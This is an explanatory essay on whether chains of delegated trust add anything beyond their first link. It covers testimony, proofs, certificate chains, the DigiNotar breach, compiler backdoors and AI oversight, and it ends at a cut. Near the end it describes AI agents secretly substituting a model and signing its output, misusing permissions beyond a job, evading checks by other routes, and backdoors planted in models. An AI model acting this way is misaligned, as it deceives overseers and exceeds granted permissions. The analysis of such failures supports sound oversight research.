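# Does a chain of delegated trust add anything beyond its first link?

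## What does it mean for a chain of trust to reduce to its first link?

A chain of trust is a series of people, programs or institutions in which each member vouches for the next. Patients let a surgeon operate because a hospital hired her, and they go to that hospital because a regulator inspects it. A web browser accepts a bank's site because a certificate authority, a company that confirms who owns which site, has signed the site's certificate. Hardly anyone can personally check more than a small part of what they act on, so most of what people believe about medicine, history or the safety of a bridge reaches them through such chains. Some proposals for supervising very capable AI systems have the same structure.

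The common suspicion that a chain of delegated trust adds nothing is partly right. On this view, everything depends on the first link, and the later links only pass on the trustworthiness it already had. But the view combines two claims that need separate treatment, and a few terms help distinguish them.

Each member of the chain is a *link*, which can be a person, a program, a mathematical theory or an AI model. One link *vouches* for the next when it asserts, on some stated ground, that others can rely on the next link's output. The *first link* is the one the user trusts without another link's word. Engineers who build certificate systems call it the root or the trust anchor. *Trust Anchor Management Requirements* (Reddy and Wallace, 2010) explains that a cryptographic key in those systems counts as trusted only if somebody has installed it as an anchor or if a path of certificates leads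 from it back to one.

A chain of trust has to start with a link that no other link vouches for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* illustrates why. Suppose I will believe Alice only once Bill has confirmed that she tells the truth, and Bill only once Carly has confirmed the same of him. Either the chain circles back to Alice, or I need Donald to vouch for Carly, someone else to vouch for Donald, and so on without end. A first link stops this because the user trusts it without another link's word. The user may still have excellent reasons for that trust, such as years of acquaintance.

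### Dependence and power

In this example, the user trusts only A, a retired schoolteacher who knows no astronomy. For decades, A has kept a notebook of eclipses predicted by B, an astronomer, and has gone outside on each date to look. A vouches for B based on the notebook. B vouches for C, a former student whose work B has examined closely. The user asks C whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. C says yes, and the user acts on that answer.

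Now suppose A invented the notebook. The user then has no reason to think B is any good, and so no reason to believe C. C might still be right, but the user is no longer entitled to rely on C. This is the claim about *dependence*, that if A is bad, everything after A is suspect.

The claim about *power*, by contrast, is that C can accept nothing that A could not have accepted. In the example this is plainly false, because A, working alone, had no way to settle anything about the sky in 2130. Once A has vouched for B and B for C, A can also take C's word, which makes the claim trivially true of every chain. The useful comparison is therefore with what A could do before the other links were added.

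So the user can depend on A completely and still get from C something A never had. The eclipse example comes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001), which asks how a novice can reasonably identify an expert. Goldman's account shows how A can do this. Whether a layperson can judge a statement depends on the layperson's situation. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse years ahead, but anyone in the street can see whether it happens on the day. A can therefore check B's answers without being able to produce them. If B keeps correctly answering questions that have very many possible answers, luck becomes a poor explanation, and A may infer that B has a method A lacks.

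A's notebook has no entry for 2130, and A has never tested C. So the user has to assume that a method that worked on past eclipses will work on distant ones, and that B can tell a good student from a bad one. Goldman thinks the second assumption is plausible, though he notes that some experts train and certify people more strictly than others. Most of what the chain adds, and much of what could go wrong with it, comes from assumptions like these.

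The dependence claim can also fail while the other claim holds. Suppose C reports that 8,051 is 83 times 97. Once the user multiplies the two numbers, they no longer need to trust A or C, so the dependence claim fails. But A could have found the factors by trying one divisor after another, so C accepts nothing that A could not have accepted.

Philosophers of testimony defend a principle that sounds like the power claim. *Testimony, Transmission, and Safety* gives the intuition behind it, which is that nobody can learn through testimony what no one in the chain of speakers ever knew. A stricter version, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, requires the *first speaker* to know the thing in some way other than by being told.

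But the first speaker is the source of the information, which in the eclipse example is C. The first link is A, where the user's trust starts. The vouching runs from A to C, and the answer runs from C to the user. Even if the principle is correct, C could still know many things that A could not.

A person in the middle of the chain doesn't need to believe what they pass on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Stella, a creationist teacher who tells her class, following the textbook, that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. She doesn't believe it, so she doesn't know it, but many philosophers think her pupils come to know it. Philosophers who hold that the first speaker must know can accept this, since the biologists behind the textbook did know. Others reject even that requirement and offer cases in which the hearer knows although the first speaker did not.

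### Three kinds of gain

A longer chain might be better than a shorter one in three ways, and whether it adds anything often depends on which of the three we measure.

*Reach* is what a chain can accept or decide at all. For example, C can settle the date of the 2130 eclipse, which A cannot do alone. *Reliability* is how often the chain is right. If B checks C's sums before C announces a date, C will announce fewer wrong dates. *Effort* is how much work the checking takes. A could add up a long table of figures by hand in a month, while C's computer does it in a morning.

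A chain of trust *collapses* when a shorter chain, or the first link alone, could accept or decide everything the longer chain can. A collapsed chain may still be useful because it makes fewer mistakes or saves someone a long calculation.

Reliability can fail to improve too, and Goldman works out exactly when. Apply his calculation to two links, A and B, that both endorse some claim H. Say A endorses H with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. A's endorsement is then four times likelier if H is true, and that ratio measures how far it should move a listener. Let B go along with A nine times in ten, whatever the facts. The ratio for the two together is

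(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9) = 4,

which is what it was before B spoke. Goldman calls someone like B a non-discriminating reflector. A thousand such followers add no more than one does. If B goes along nine times in ten when H is true but only three in ten when it is false, the ratio becomes 0.72 / 0.06, or 12. B does not have to be fully independent of A for this. B might run a separate experiment, or might hear out A's reasons and look for objections A had missed. What counts is that B has some chance of balking at a falsehood that A has swallowed.

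### Theories, proofs and judges

Logic is a good place to study collapse because it defines exactly what a theory can accept. A *formal theory* consists of a precise language, starting assumptions called axioms, and rules for deriving one statement from others. A *proof* is a finite sequence of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A statement is *provable* if some proof ends with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that one can always decide whether a given sequence is a proof. A simple program can do this without understanding the statements, though finding a proof can be very hard.

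A theory is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent theory proves every statement in its language, so it is useless as a guide. A theory is *sound* if it proves only true statements, which is a stronger requirement. For example, a theory whose only axiom is that Sydney is the capital of Australia is consistent, because no contradiction follows from the axiom, but it is unsound, because the axiom is false. A person or program is sound in the same sense if it accepts only true claims, even if it rejects many true ones.

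One theory's trust in another has to be expressed as a statement. A relatively weak statement of trust is that the other theory is consistent. A stronger one, called a *reflection principle*, is that everything the other theory proves is true, though the principle may cover only statements of a restricted kind.

Collapse is close to what logicians call a *conservative extension*. One theory is a conservative extension of another if it contains the other but proves nothing new in the other's language. For example, adding the word "dozen" to arithmetic, with an axiom that a dozen is twelve, gives new theorems about dozens but no new theorems that can be stated without the word.

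A theory "accepts" whatever it can prove, however long the proof, but a person or a computer accepts only what they can work through in the time available. This difference matters for the three measures. Shortening a million-page proof to ten pages within the same theory doesn't change what the theory can prove, but it lets a human reader accept a theorem that was out of reach in practice.

A reader cannot question a written proof, so computer scientists also study an interactive arrangement, in which a *prover* argues for a claim and a weaker *judge*, or verifier, decides whether to accept it. The judge need not trust the prover. Imagine a colour-blind judge holding two balls that look identical to her, and a prover who insists that one is red and the other green. She puts the balls behind her back, swaps them or not according to a coin toss, then shows them again and asks the prover whether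 she swapped them. If the balls are the same, the prover can only guess, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million. Twenty correct answers therefore give her good reason to believe that the balls differ in colour, even though she cannot see the difference herself.

### Why the question arises for AI

An AI system may produce a program, a proof or a research plan that the people who asked for it cannot check, because it is too hard or there is too much of it. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods by which a weaker overseer supervises a stronger AI system. In *debate*, two provers argue for opposing answers before a judge. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes the hope that this competition will reveal things the judge would otherwise miss. *Amplification* splits a hard question among many copies of a limited overseer,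 or of a model trained to imitate one, and combines their answers. People may also use a weaker system they understand to check a stronger one they don't, which forms a chain where the people are A, the weaker system is B and the stronger system is C.

AI systems already fill something like B's role. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), to which more than a hundred researchers and officials contributed, reports that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their own companies, including in safety evaluations. It also warns that nobody has verified the alignment of these overseers, meaning whether they pursue what their developers intend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production, so there is little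 public evidence that the overseers now in use follow the designs theorists have analysed.

Descriptions of such schemes often establish that the chain depends on its first link, but not whether it can do more than that link could alone. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), for example, describes hierarchies of AI evaluators, each supervised by another, as "ultimately grounded in human judgement". That can be true whether the hierarchy can judge far more than any human could or no more than a human could.

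In a discussion of *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, asks how people who cannot tell good arguments about AI safety from bad ones could be justified in trusting an AI's arguments. He suspects that elaborate answers resemble perpetual motion machines, complicated enough that the inventor has lost track of how the conservation laws apply. The post's author replies that trust can survive a long series of handovers if each is small and no model is secretly working against the process. Stuart Armstrong's proposal for a chain of AIs, in which each vouches for a more capable one, faces the same challenge.

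Conservation of trust is too strong as a general law, because A's notebook is a counterexample. The notebook works because A can look up on the day of the eclipse and check. Yudkowsky grants that people can train a system to solve problems whose solutions they can verify. His worry is about questions whose answers people can never check, or can check only when it is too late to help, and many questions about AI safety seem to be of this kind.

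### Grounds for vouching

What a link adds therefore depends on the previous link's grounds for vouching for it. One ground is *proof*, where A has a formal argument that everything B accepts is true. This is the most demanding ground, and it covers only what A's own assumptions can express and support. Another is *test*, as with the notebook, where A compares B's answers with results A can read and then extrapolates.

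A third ground is *interaction*. The colour-blind judge relies on it, and so does a novice who listens to two experts argue, though less securely. Goldman allows that if one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the novice has some evidence about which of them knows more, even if the novice can't understand the objections. He also warns that a polished, quick speaker can give the same impression without knowing more.

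The remaining ground is *reputation*: credentials, the agreement of other experts, and the absence of an obvious motive to mislead. It is often the easiest ground to find, but it needs checking. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those that drug companies funded.

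## What do chains of certificates and compilers add to their root?

A web browser checks a chain of certificates almost every time it opens a page. The check follows published rules, so certificates are a good case for examining exactly what each link adds.

The chain relies on digital signatures. A bank's website has two keys, both very large numbers. The bank keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Only someone with the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. A browser can use the bank's public key to tell the bank from an impostor, but first it has to find out which key is the bank's. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular name.

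### How a browser checks a path

*Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, 2008), usually called RFC 5280, sets out the procedure for checking a chain of certificates. Suppose a root authority has signed a certificate for an intermediate authority, which has signed one for bank.example. The browser's maker has already installed the root's name and public key in the browser.

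The browser uses the root's key to check the signature on the intermediate's certificate. It confirms that the certificate is in date, that nobody has revoked it and that the issuer's name matches the root's. It also checks that the certificate allows the intermediate to sign other certificates. Without this last check, anyone with a certificate for a small website could issue one for the bank. The browser then replaces the root's name and key with the intermediate's and runs the same checks on the next certificate. At the end of the path it has a public key for bank.example, which it did not have at the start.

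An authority can also limit what the next one may do. A path-length limit of zero lets an intermediate sign certificates for websites but not for further authorities. A name constraint restricts it to certain names, such as those under example.com. A later certificate cannot loosen an earlier limit. If it adds another name constraint, the browser accepts only names that satisfy both. For example, example.com followed by foo.example.com leaves only names under foo.example.com, while example.com followed by example.net leaves none. However, Cooper warns that constraining web addresses does not protect against misuse of email addresses.

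Intermediates make the system more reliable because the root's private key can stay offline, typically in a guarded room, while the intermediates do the daily signing. If a thief steals an intermediate's key, the root can revoke the intermediate's certificate and issue one for a replacement, and nobody has to install a new root in every browser. Name and path-length limits reduce the damage the thief can do in the meantime.

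They also add information that the root lacks. The staff of a university's own certificate authority may know which department runs which server, while the root's staff have never heard of either. The information comes from the far end of the chain, as with the astronomer's student in the eclipse example.

But intermediates are not evidence that the root is honest. The root's key is an input to the procedure, and the browser trusts it because someone delivered it by a reliable route outside the certificate system. A dishonest root could have invented every intermediate below it. It could also state limits on itself in its own certificate, but RFC 5280 does not require software to enforce them. IETF's *Using Trust Anchor Constraints during Certification Path Processing* describes how software can enforce such limits, but then the protection comes from the software.

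Some improvements make a chain easier to check without extending its reach. Certificates can list the policies under which an authority issued them, and the 2008 method for combining those lists could take exponentially long in the worst case, which an attacker could exploit to overload a server. IETF (2024) replaced it with an equivalent, faster method.

### Trust that runs down

Knowing whose key you have is different from knowing whether its owner is a good judge of other people's keys. In 1996 Maurer, in *Modelling a Public-Key Infrastructure*, gave a logic that keeps the two apart and describes what a user, Alice, can conclude. It has four kinds of statement:

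- Aut(X): Alice has X's authentic public key.
- Trust(X, i): Alice trusts X at level i.
- Cert(X, Y): X has signed a certificate for Y's key.
- Rec(X, Y, i): X has signed a recommendation that others trust Y at level i.

Trust at level 1 means relying on someone to certify keys. Level 2 means relying on them to recommend people who certify keys, level 3 means relying on them to recommend people who make such recommendations, and so on. Someone trusted at a higher level is also trusted at every lower one. There are two rules, in which "⊢" means "lets Alice conclude":

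Aut(X), Trust(X, 1), Cert(X, Y) ⊢ Aut(Y)

Aut(X), Trust(X, i+1), Rec(X, Y, i) ⊢ Trust(Y, i)

The second rule makes a recommendation cost one level. To give Y trust at level i, X must already have level i+1.

Suppose Alice wants Bob's key. She has X's authentic key and trusts X at level 2. X has certified Y's key and recommended Y at level 1, and Y has certified Bob's key. Alice can reason as follows:

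1. Aut(X), Trust(X, 2), Rec(X, Y, 1) ⊢ Trust(Y, 1)
2. Aut(X), Trust(X, 1), Cert(X, Y) ⊢ Aut(Y)
3. Aut(Y), Trust(Y, 1), Cert(Y, Bob) ⊢ Aut(Bob)

Alice now has Bob's key, although she started with no opinion about Y. But she can't use Y's recommendations of anyone else, because she trusts Y only at level 1. If she had trusted X at level 5, four recommendations in a row would have reduced that trust to level 1. No rule raises a level, so the trust Alice grants at the start limits how long the chain can be. Maurer thinks trust weakens so quickly along such a path that a sensible system would use only a few levels.

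The same logic shows why intermediates cannot vouch for their root. Suppose Alice has X's key but no view on X's honesty. She trusts Y at level 2 and holds a recommendation of X that Y appears to have signed. Her only copy of Y's key comes from a certificate that X signed, so a dishonest X could have made up a key, labelled it as Y's and used it to recommend himself without Y knowing. The rules correctly prevent Alice from concluding that X is trustworthy, because she needs Aut(Y) to use the recommendation and can get it only by already trusting X.

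### Whether trust passes along at all

Maurer's Alice decides in advance whose recommendations she will accept. Christianson and Harbison (1997), in *Why isn't trust transitive?*, object to systems that take this decision away from her. Such systems infer that A trusts C whenever A trusts B and B trusts C, so B can add to A's assumptions without A's consent, and perhaps without A knowing.

*Living in an Impossible World* (Christianson, 2013) develops the objection. Suppose Alice trusts Bob but believes that Rob is an attacker. If trust were transitive and Bob decided to trust Rob, Alice would be trusting Rob too. Trust means accepting a risk, so Alice could not control her own risks or even know what they were.

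Trust can fail to be transitive even when everyone is honest about what they know. Bob has had excellent service from Carol's garage and recommends it to Alice, who trusts his advice on garages. But Carol takes such care with Bob's car because she is attracted to him, and Alice gets worse service. Bob was right to trust Carol with his own car, but his experience was a poor guide to how she would treat Alice's.

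Certificates spread trust in the same way. In one of Christianson's examples, Edwina wants George's key. Neither her own authority nor the one above it has the key, but a third authority on another branch does. To accept the key, Edwina has to assume that her authority was right to trust the one above it, and that the one above was right to trust the third. If every client may need any other client's key, everyone ends up trusting every authority in the tree.

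The objection does not apply when Alice can check the work she relies on. If Bob issues a safety certificate based on Carol's tests, and the tests are public, Alice can repeat them, so she can rely on Carol's work without having to trust Carol.

Browser users are in a worse position than Maurer's Alice. Most have never looked at the list of root authorities their browser came with. The list usually has more than a hundred authorities, and almost all of them can certify any site, so an attacker needs to break into only one.

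### DigiNotar

In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that the major browsers trusted. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* reports that investigators found traces of the attack from as early as 17 June and counted 531 fraudulent certificates for 344 domain names. One of them was valid for any domain name directly under google.com. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, computers at 300,000 internet addresses queried DigiNotar's servers to check whether that certificate was still valid between 4 August and 29 August, when DigiNotar revoked it. More than 99% of the addresses were in Iran. Browsers send such queries when they receive a certificate, so someone was probably impersonating Google to read Iranians' email. The number of victims is uncertain because the number of addresses may not match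 the number of people.

The intruder had used DigiNotar's own systems to sign the certificates, so the signatures were genuine and a browser following RFC 5280 would accept the certificates. Independent audits had not prevented the breach either. *Operation Black Tulip*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, notes that an outside auditor had examined DigiNotar every year against a European standard for certificate authorities.

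Revocation failed as well, because an authority can revoke only the certificates it knows about. SecurityWeek, citing the final investigation, reported that the intruder controlled all eight of DigiNotar's certificate servers and had altered the log files. CCDCOE's *DigiNotar (2011)* describes the list of 531 certificates as incomplete and says nobody can establish the true number. Microsoft, Google and Mozilla responded by withdrawing trust from everything DigiNotar had signed, including the certificates of legitimate Dutch government sites, and the company went bankrupt.

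The fraud came to light because Google's Chrome browser had a built-in list of the keys that could be used to certify Google's own sites, and DigiNotar's key was not on it. A user in Iran saw the resulting warning and asked about it on a Google help forum. The warning relied on information that the browser had received independently of DigiNotar.

### A record outside the root

A built-in list works for a few large companies, but browser makers could not keep one for every site. Certificate Transparency, which Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper specified in 2013, offers similar protection to everyone. It requires authorities to publicly log the certificates they issue, so that site owners can look for ones they never ordered.

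Before issuing a certificate, the authority submits it to several logs. Each log returns a signed promise to publish it, usually within a day, and the authority passes these promises on with the certificate. Chrome and Safari have rejected new certificates without them since 2018, and desktop Firefox has done so since February 2025.

The log's operator could try to delete an embarrassing entry, so the log uses a structure called a Merkle tree. A program computes a short fingerprint of each certificate, then a fingerprint of each pair of fingerprints, and so on until a single fingerprint covers the entire log. Changing any certificate would change that final fingerprint. Anyone can check that a certificate is in a log of a billion entries with about thirty fingerprints, and a similar check confirms that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries.

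If browsers had required public logging in 2011, the intruder would have had to disclose the google.com certificate or see browsers reject it. The extra reliability comes from site owners, because a company like Google knows which certificates it ordered. The logs require some new trust, since an operator could break its promise to publish a certificate or show different people different versions of the log. Browsers therefore require promises from more than one log, and independent monitors can compare the versions they receive.

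Certificate Transparency does not stop an authority from issuing a bad certificate, and it helps only if someone reads the logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian authority that Microsoft trusted, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a widely used Cloudflare service. Cloudflare had not asked for them. They were in the public logs, but Cloudflare did not find out until September 2025 and blamed gaps in its own monitoring. Fina said it had issued them for internal testing.

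Other recent changes make the system less dependent on revocation. In April 2025 the authorities and browser makers who set the industry's rules voted to cut the maximum life of a website certificate from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, 100 in 2027 and 47 in 2029. A stolen key will stop working sooner, even if nobody notices the theft. In August 2025 Let's Encrypt, the largest authority, switched off the service that answered browsers' queries about revoked certificates, and it now relies on published lists instead.

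Since September 2025, certificate authorities have had to check from several places on the internet who controls a site, and refuse a certificate if the results disagree. This makes it harder for an attacker to fool them by diverting traffic in one place. Browser makers also still remove roots. Chrome stopped accepting new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock at the end of July 2025, after what Google described as a pattern of compliance failures.

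### Compilers that compile themselves

A compiler translates source code, which programmers can read, into machine code, which computers run and people can barely read. Many compilers are written in the language they translate, so programmers use version 4 to build version 5 and version 5 to build version 6. Anyone who trusts version 6 is in effect trusting versions 4 and 5 too.

Ken Thompson described in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how such a chain can pass on a hidden fault. Suppose someone tampers with the machine code of version 4. The altered compiler works normally except in two cases. When it translates the program that checks passwords, it adds a back door. When it translates a compiler, it adds both alterations to the result. Versions 5 and 6 then have the fault even though their source code is clean, so a programmer could read every line of it and find nothing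 wrong.

Adding more versions does not weaken the fault, because each one depends on the version that built it. The fault survives only if it keeps recognising compilers, so a thorough redesign might remove it by accident, but nobody could tell from the source code whether that had happened.

David A. Wheeler's method for detecting such a fault, *diverse double-compiling*, uses a second compiler from outside the chain. Say we have a suspect compiler's machine code, E, and its clean source code, S. In the simplest case, E is supposed to be what S produces when it compiles itself. The check has three steps:

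1. Use an unrelated compiler, T, to compile S. Call the result E1.
2. Use E1 to compile S again. Call the result E2.
3. Compare E2 with E, bit by bit.

E1 will not match E, because T and the suspect compiler generate machine code differently. But if T works properly, E1 should behave exactly as S specifies. An untampered E would also have been compiled from S by a compiler that behaves as S specifies, so E2 and E should be identical, provided that compiling the same source always gives the same output. If E contains Thompson's fault, the two will differ.

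Wheeler's 2009 dissertation proves that the method works under stated assumptions. He also applied it to four compilers, including the large industrial compiler GCC and a small Lisp compiler with a deliberate fault, which the method exposed. T can have faults as long as they don't affect this job. To escape detection, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways. A match shows only that E corresponds to S, so a back door written openly in S would pass.

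Another approach is to make the first link small enough to read. GNU Guix, a project that distributes free software, used to build its packages from about 250 megabytes of existing machine code. In 2023 it announced that it had reduced this seed to a program of 357 bytes. The seed fits on half a page as 714 hexadecimal digits, and a patient expert can work out what every byte does.

The seed can only turn hexadecimal digits into machine code. Programmers use it to build a slightly more capable translator, use that to build a better one, and continue through a simple C compiler to GCC and more than 22,000 packages. The seed could not compile a line of C by itself, so the chain can build far more than its first link can. The added ability comes from the source code that people supply at each stage. Someone still has to read that code, but this is feasible, as reading 250 megabytes of machine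 code hardly was. The process still depends on a processor, an operating system, and an existing build manager many thousands of times larger than the seed.

### Delegation among AI agents

AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with software tools, now delegate work to one another. Two papers from 2026 examine what can go wrong when every agent passes its own checks but nobody checks the chain as a whole.

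*Beyond Proof of Possession* (Gallo, 2026) is about permissions. Suppose a user lets a research agent read a company's sales records, and the research agent passes the job to a database agent. The database agent also has a key that lets it change the records, which it needs for other work. If it changes a record during this job, a check of only the agent and its key will approve the change, because both are genuine and are the same ones used for legitimate changes. Gallo proves that, in general, a check that ignores history cannot distinguish two actions that differ only in their history.

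His alternative is to carry the original permissions along with the job. If *C*₀ is the set of permissions the user granted and *C*ᵢ is the set after i handovers, each handover must satisfy

*C*ᵢ₊₁ ⊆ *C*ᵢ,

which means that an agent can pass on some or all of the permissions it received with the job but cannot add any. No permission missing from *C*₀ can then appear later, and the database agent's change would fail the check. As Gallo acknowledges, shrinking permissions are an old idea, and name constraints on certificates work in much the same way. For permissions, the claim that a chain can do no more than its first link is true by design, and it is what the user wants. But the guarantee covers only actions that go through the check. An agent that found another route to the database would escape it.

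An agent's permission to do a job doesn't show how it did the job. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou (2026) considers an agent that has a valid certificate for one model but secretly runs another and signs the output. Every signature is valid, but an auditor can catch the switch by running the declared model on the same input and comparing the results.

Suppose four agents work in sequence, and nobody can repeat agent 2's work. The auditor reruns agents 3 and 4, and both pass, which shows that they handled their inputs faithfully. But agent 3's input came from agent 2 and could be anything. Zhou's Chain Verifiability Theorem generalises this. If nobody can verify one agent, no later output can be traced back to the original request through verified steps, however carefully the auditor checks the later agents. A missing handover record has the same effect.

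How often this happens depends on the models. Zhou gave nine models the same prompts repeatedly, with randomness turned down as far as possible, and measured the fraction of characters that matched between runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.987, but Kimi K2.5 scored only 0.169, not far above the average of 0.114 for outputs from different models. With a model like Kimi K2.5, this comparison would often fail to distinguish an honest rerun from a substitution. Zhou therefore recommends putting the most repeatable models in the middle of a chain and the least repeatable at the end.

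A model can also pass the test and still misbehave on some prompts. If it passes on 50 randomly chosen prompts, the auditor can be 99% confident that it differs from the declared model on at most 8.9% of similar prompts. With 500 prompts, the figure falls to 0.9%. A model that misbehaved only on one rare phrase would probably pass. When Zhou planted back doors in three small open models, reruns caught at least 90% of the altered models in every test configuration, because planting the back doors had also changed the models' answers to ordinary prompts. A more careful attacker might avoid changing those answers.

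A chain that includes an unverifiable agent can still be trusted if something else confirms that agent's output. Zhou suggests having a person review it, running the step twice, or using hardware that certifies which program ran. The user can also ignore the unverified step if the final answer is easy to check directly, like the factors of 8,051.

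## Does a chain become less reliable as it grows longer?

A story deserves less belief if it has passed through ten people than if it comes from one eyewitness, and more if ten eyewitnesses tell it separately. The English clergyman George Hooper tried to quantify both effects in *A Calculation of the Credibility of Human Testimony* (1699).

Hooper used money to measure how strongly a person believes a report. If a messenger brings you news of a £1,200 windfall, and you would pay up to £200 to insure yourself against the news being false, then the news is worth a certain £1,000 to you, and the messenger has given you five sixths of certainty. If the news instead reaches you through a second, equally reliable messenger who heard it from the first, you get five sixths of five sixths, or 25/36. In general, *n* reporters in series who each pass on a share *p* leave you with *p*ⁿ of certainty,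 so ten reporters at 0.95 leave you with about 0.60.

Hooper reasoned that each new witness in parallel supplies the same fraction of the certainty still missing. If each witness alone provides 5/6 of certainty, two leave a sixth of a sixth missing and so provide 35/36, and three provide 215/216. For *n* witnesses who each provide *p*, the total is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Both formulas need correcting when the question has a yes-or-no answer. The series formula gives the chance that nobody garbled the message, but two errors cancel out, so the last report is right slightly more often. The correct figure is (1 + (2*p* − 1)ⁿ)/2, or 0.67 for ten links that are each 0.95 reliable. As the chain grows, this figure falls towards one half, the accuracy of a coin toss.

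The parallel formula has a worse problem. By Hooper's arithmetic, ten witnesses who each give half of full certainty together give 1023/1024. But if "half" means that they are right half the time, their agreement is no more evidence than ten matching coin tosses. Hooper's formula gives the chance that at least one witness is right, but witnesses who agree are either all right or all wrong. If yes and no were equally likely to begin with, the odds that they are right are *p*ⁿ to (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Two witnesses at five sixths then give odds of 25 to 1, where Hooper had 35 to 1.

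Agreement is much stronger evidence when there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose two people separately read the winning number in a lottery with 10,000 tickets, each is right five times in six, and a misreading is equally likely to produce any other number. If they report the same number, the odds that it is correct are about 250,000 to 1. That number was very unlikely to win, but McGrew (2025) points out in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* that this does not count against a witness when the outcome is unlikely only because it is specific. The odds would be lower if one person had copied the other, or if something about the ticket made one particular misreading more likely.

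### What a messenger cannot add

Information theory has a general result about witnesses in series, the *data-processing inequality*. Let X be the original fact, Y the first link's report and Z the second link's report. The mutual information I(X; Y) measures, in bits, how much Y reduces our uncertainty about X. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

This is because the second link has only Y to work with, and perhaps some randomness unrelated to X. Anyone who has Y could do the same work, so Z contains no information about X that isn't already in Y. A yes-or-no question with even odds has one bit of uncertainty. A single report that is right 95% of the time removes 0.71 bits of it, but a chain of ten such links removes only 0.09 bits.

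The inequality no longer applies once someone later in the chain can observe the fact directly. In the eclipse example, the astronomer's student works from observations that the schoolteacher never made, so the chain from teacher to student does more than pass a message along.

It also leaves out the work of extracting information. The number 8,051 already determines its factors, so a link that reports "83 times 97" adds no information in this sense. The user still learns the factors, which they may have been unable to work out. A chain can therefore lose information about the world at every step and still help its user settle more questions by calculation.

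### Fading foundations

A claim can be true even if the reason someone gave for it is false. Hooper's series formula leaves out this possibility, because it gives a claim no credibility once any link fails. The philosopher C. I. Lewis also overlooked it when he argued that an endless series of merely probable reasons would drive the probability of a conclusion to zero. Bertrand Russell made the same mistake and admitted it in a 1949 letter to Hans Reichenbach, who had pointed it out. Lewis never accepted the correction.

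Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *Fading Foundations and the Emergence of Justification*, work out what happens when the missing term is put back. Their example is a bacterium that may or may not have some trait. Let *q*₀ be the claim that it has the trait, *q*₁ the claim that its mother had it, *q*₂ the claim that its grandmother had it, and so on. Let *a* be the probability that a bacterium has the trait if its mother did, and *b* the probability if its mother did not. Then

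P(*q*₀) = *b* + (*a* − *b*)P(*q*₁).

The same rule gives P(*q*₁) in terms of P(*q*₂), and substituting it yields

P(*q*₀) = *b* + *b*(*a* − *b*) + (*a* − *b*)²P(*q*₂).

After *n* generations, the earliest ancestor appears only in the last term, multiplied by (*a* − *b*)ⁿ. As *n* grows, that factor shrinks towards zero and the sum of the other terms approaches *b*/(1 − *a* + *b*). With *a* = 0.99 and *b* = 0.04, the limit is 0.8, and the ancestor's influence after *n* generations is 0.95ⁿ.

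| Generations | P(*q*₀) if the ancestor had the trait | P(*q*₀) if it did not | Ancestor's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

Hooper's *p*ⁿ is the special case in which *b* is zero.

Atkinson and Peijnenburg conclude that the links in an infinite chain jointly provide the justification, and that the chain needs no foundation. Their mathematics is right, but I think they go too far in saying it needs no foundation. The limit of 0.8 is a base rate, the share of bacteria that have the trait in the long run. A biologist who had never heard of the ancestor would give the same figure. The chain no longer provides evidence about its origin, since whether the hundredth descendant has the trait tells us almost nothing about the ancestor.

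The values of *a* and *b* also need a source, here laboratory measurements, so anyone who believes the 0.8 is trusting whoever made the measurements. *A Note Concerning Infinite Regresses of Deferred Justification* makes the related objection that presenting an endless chain of reasons and asserting that it justifies its conclusion doesn't show that it does.

The same equation describes a chain of vouching. Here *q*₀ is the claim that the newest link is reliable, *q*₁ is the claim that the link that vouched for it is reliable, and so on back to the first link. Then *a* is the chance that a reliable link chooses a reliable successor, and *b* is the chance that an unreliable link does so by luck. If *a* and *b* are again 0.99 and 0.04, a chain with an unreliable first link becomes more reliable as it grows, and after a hundred handovers its newest link has about an 80% chance of being reliable.

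But the limit is very sensitive to *b*. If *b* falls from 0.04 to 0.001 while *a* stays at 0.99, the limit drops from 0.8 to 0.09. A chain whose good links almost always choose well can still end up mostly bad if it rarely recovers from a bad choice. Thompson's altered compiler is the extreme case, because it passes its fault to every compiler it builds.

If the links improve fast enough, some of the first link's influence survives however long the chain becomes. For example, if *a* − *b* is 3/4 at the first handover, 8/9 at the second, 15/16 at the third and so on, the product of these factors never falls below one half.

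### Can testimony create knowledge?

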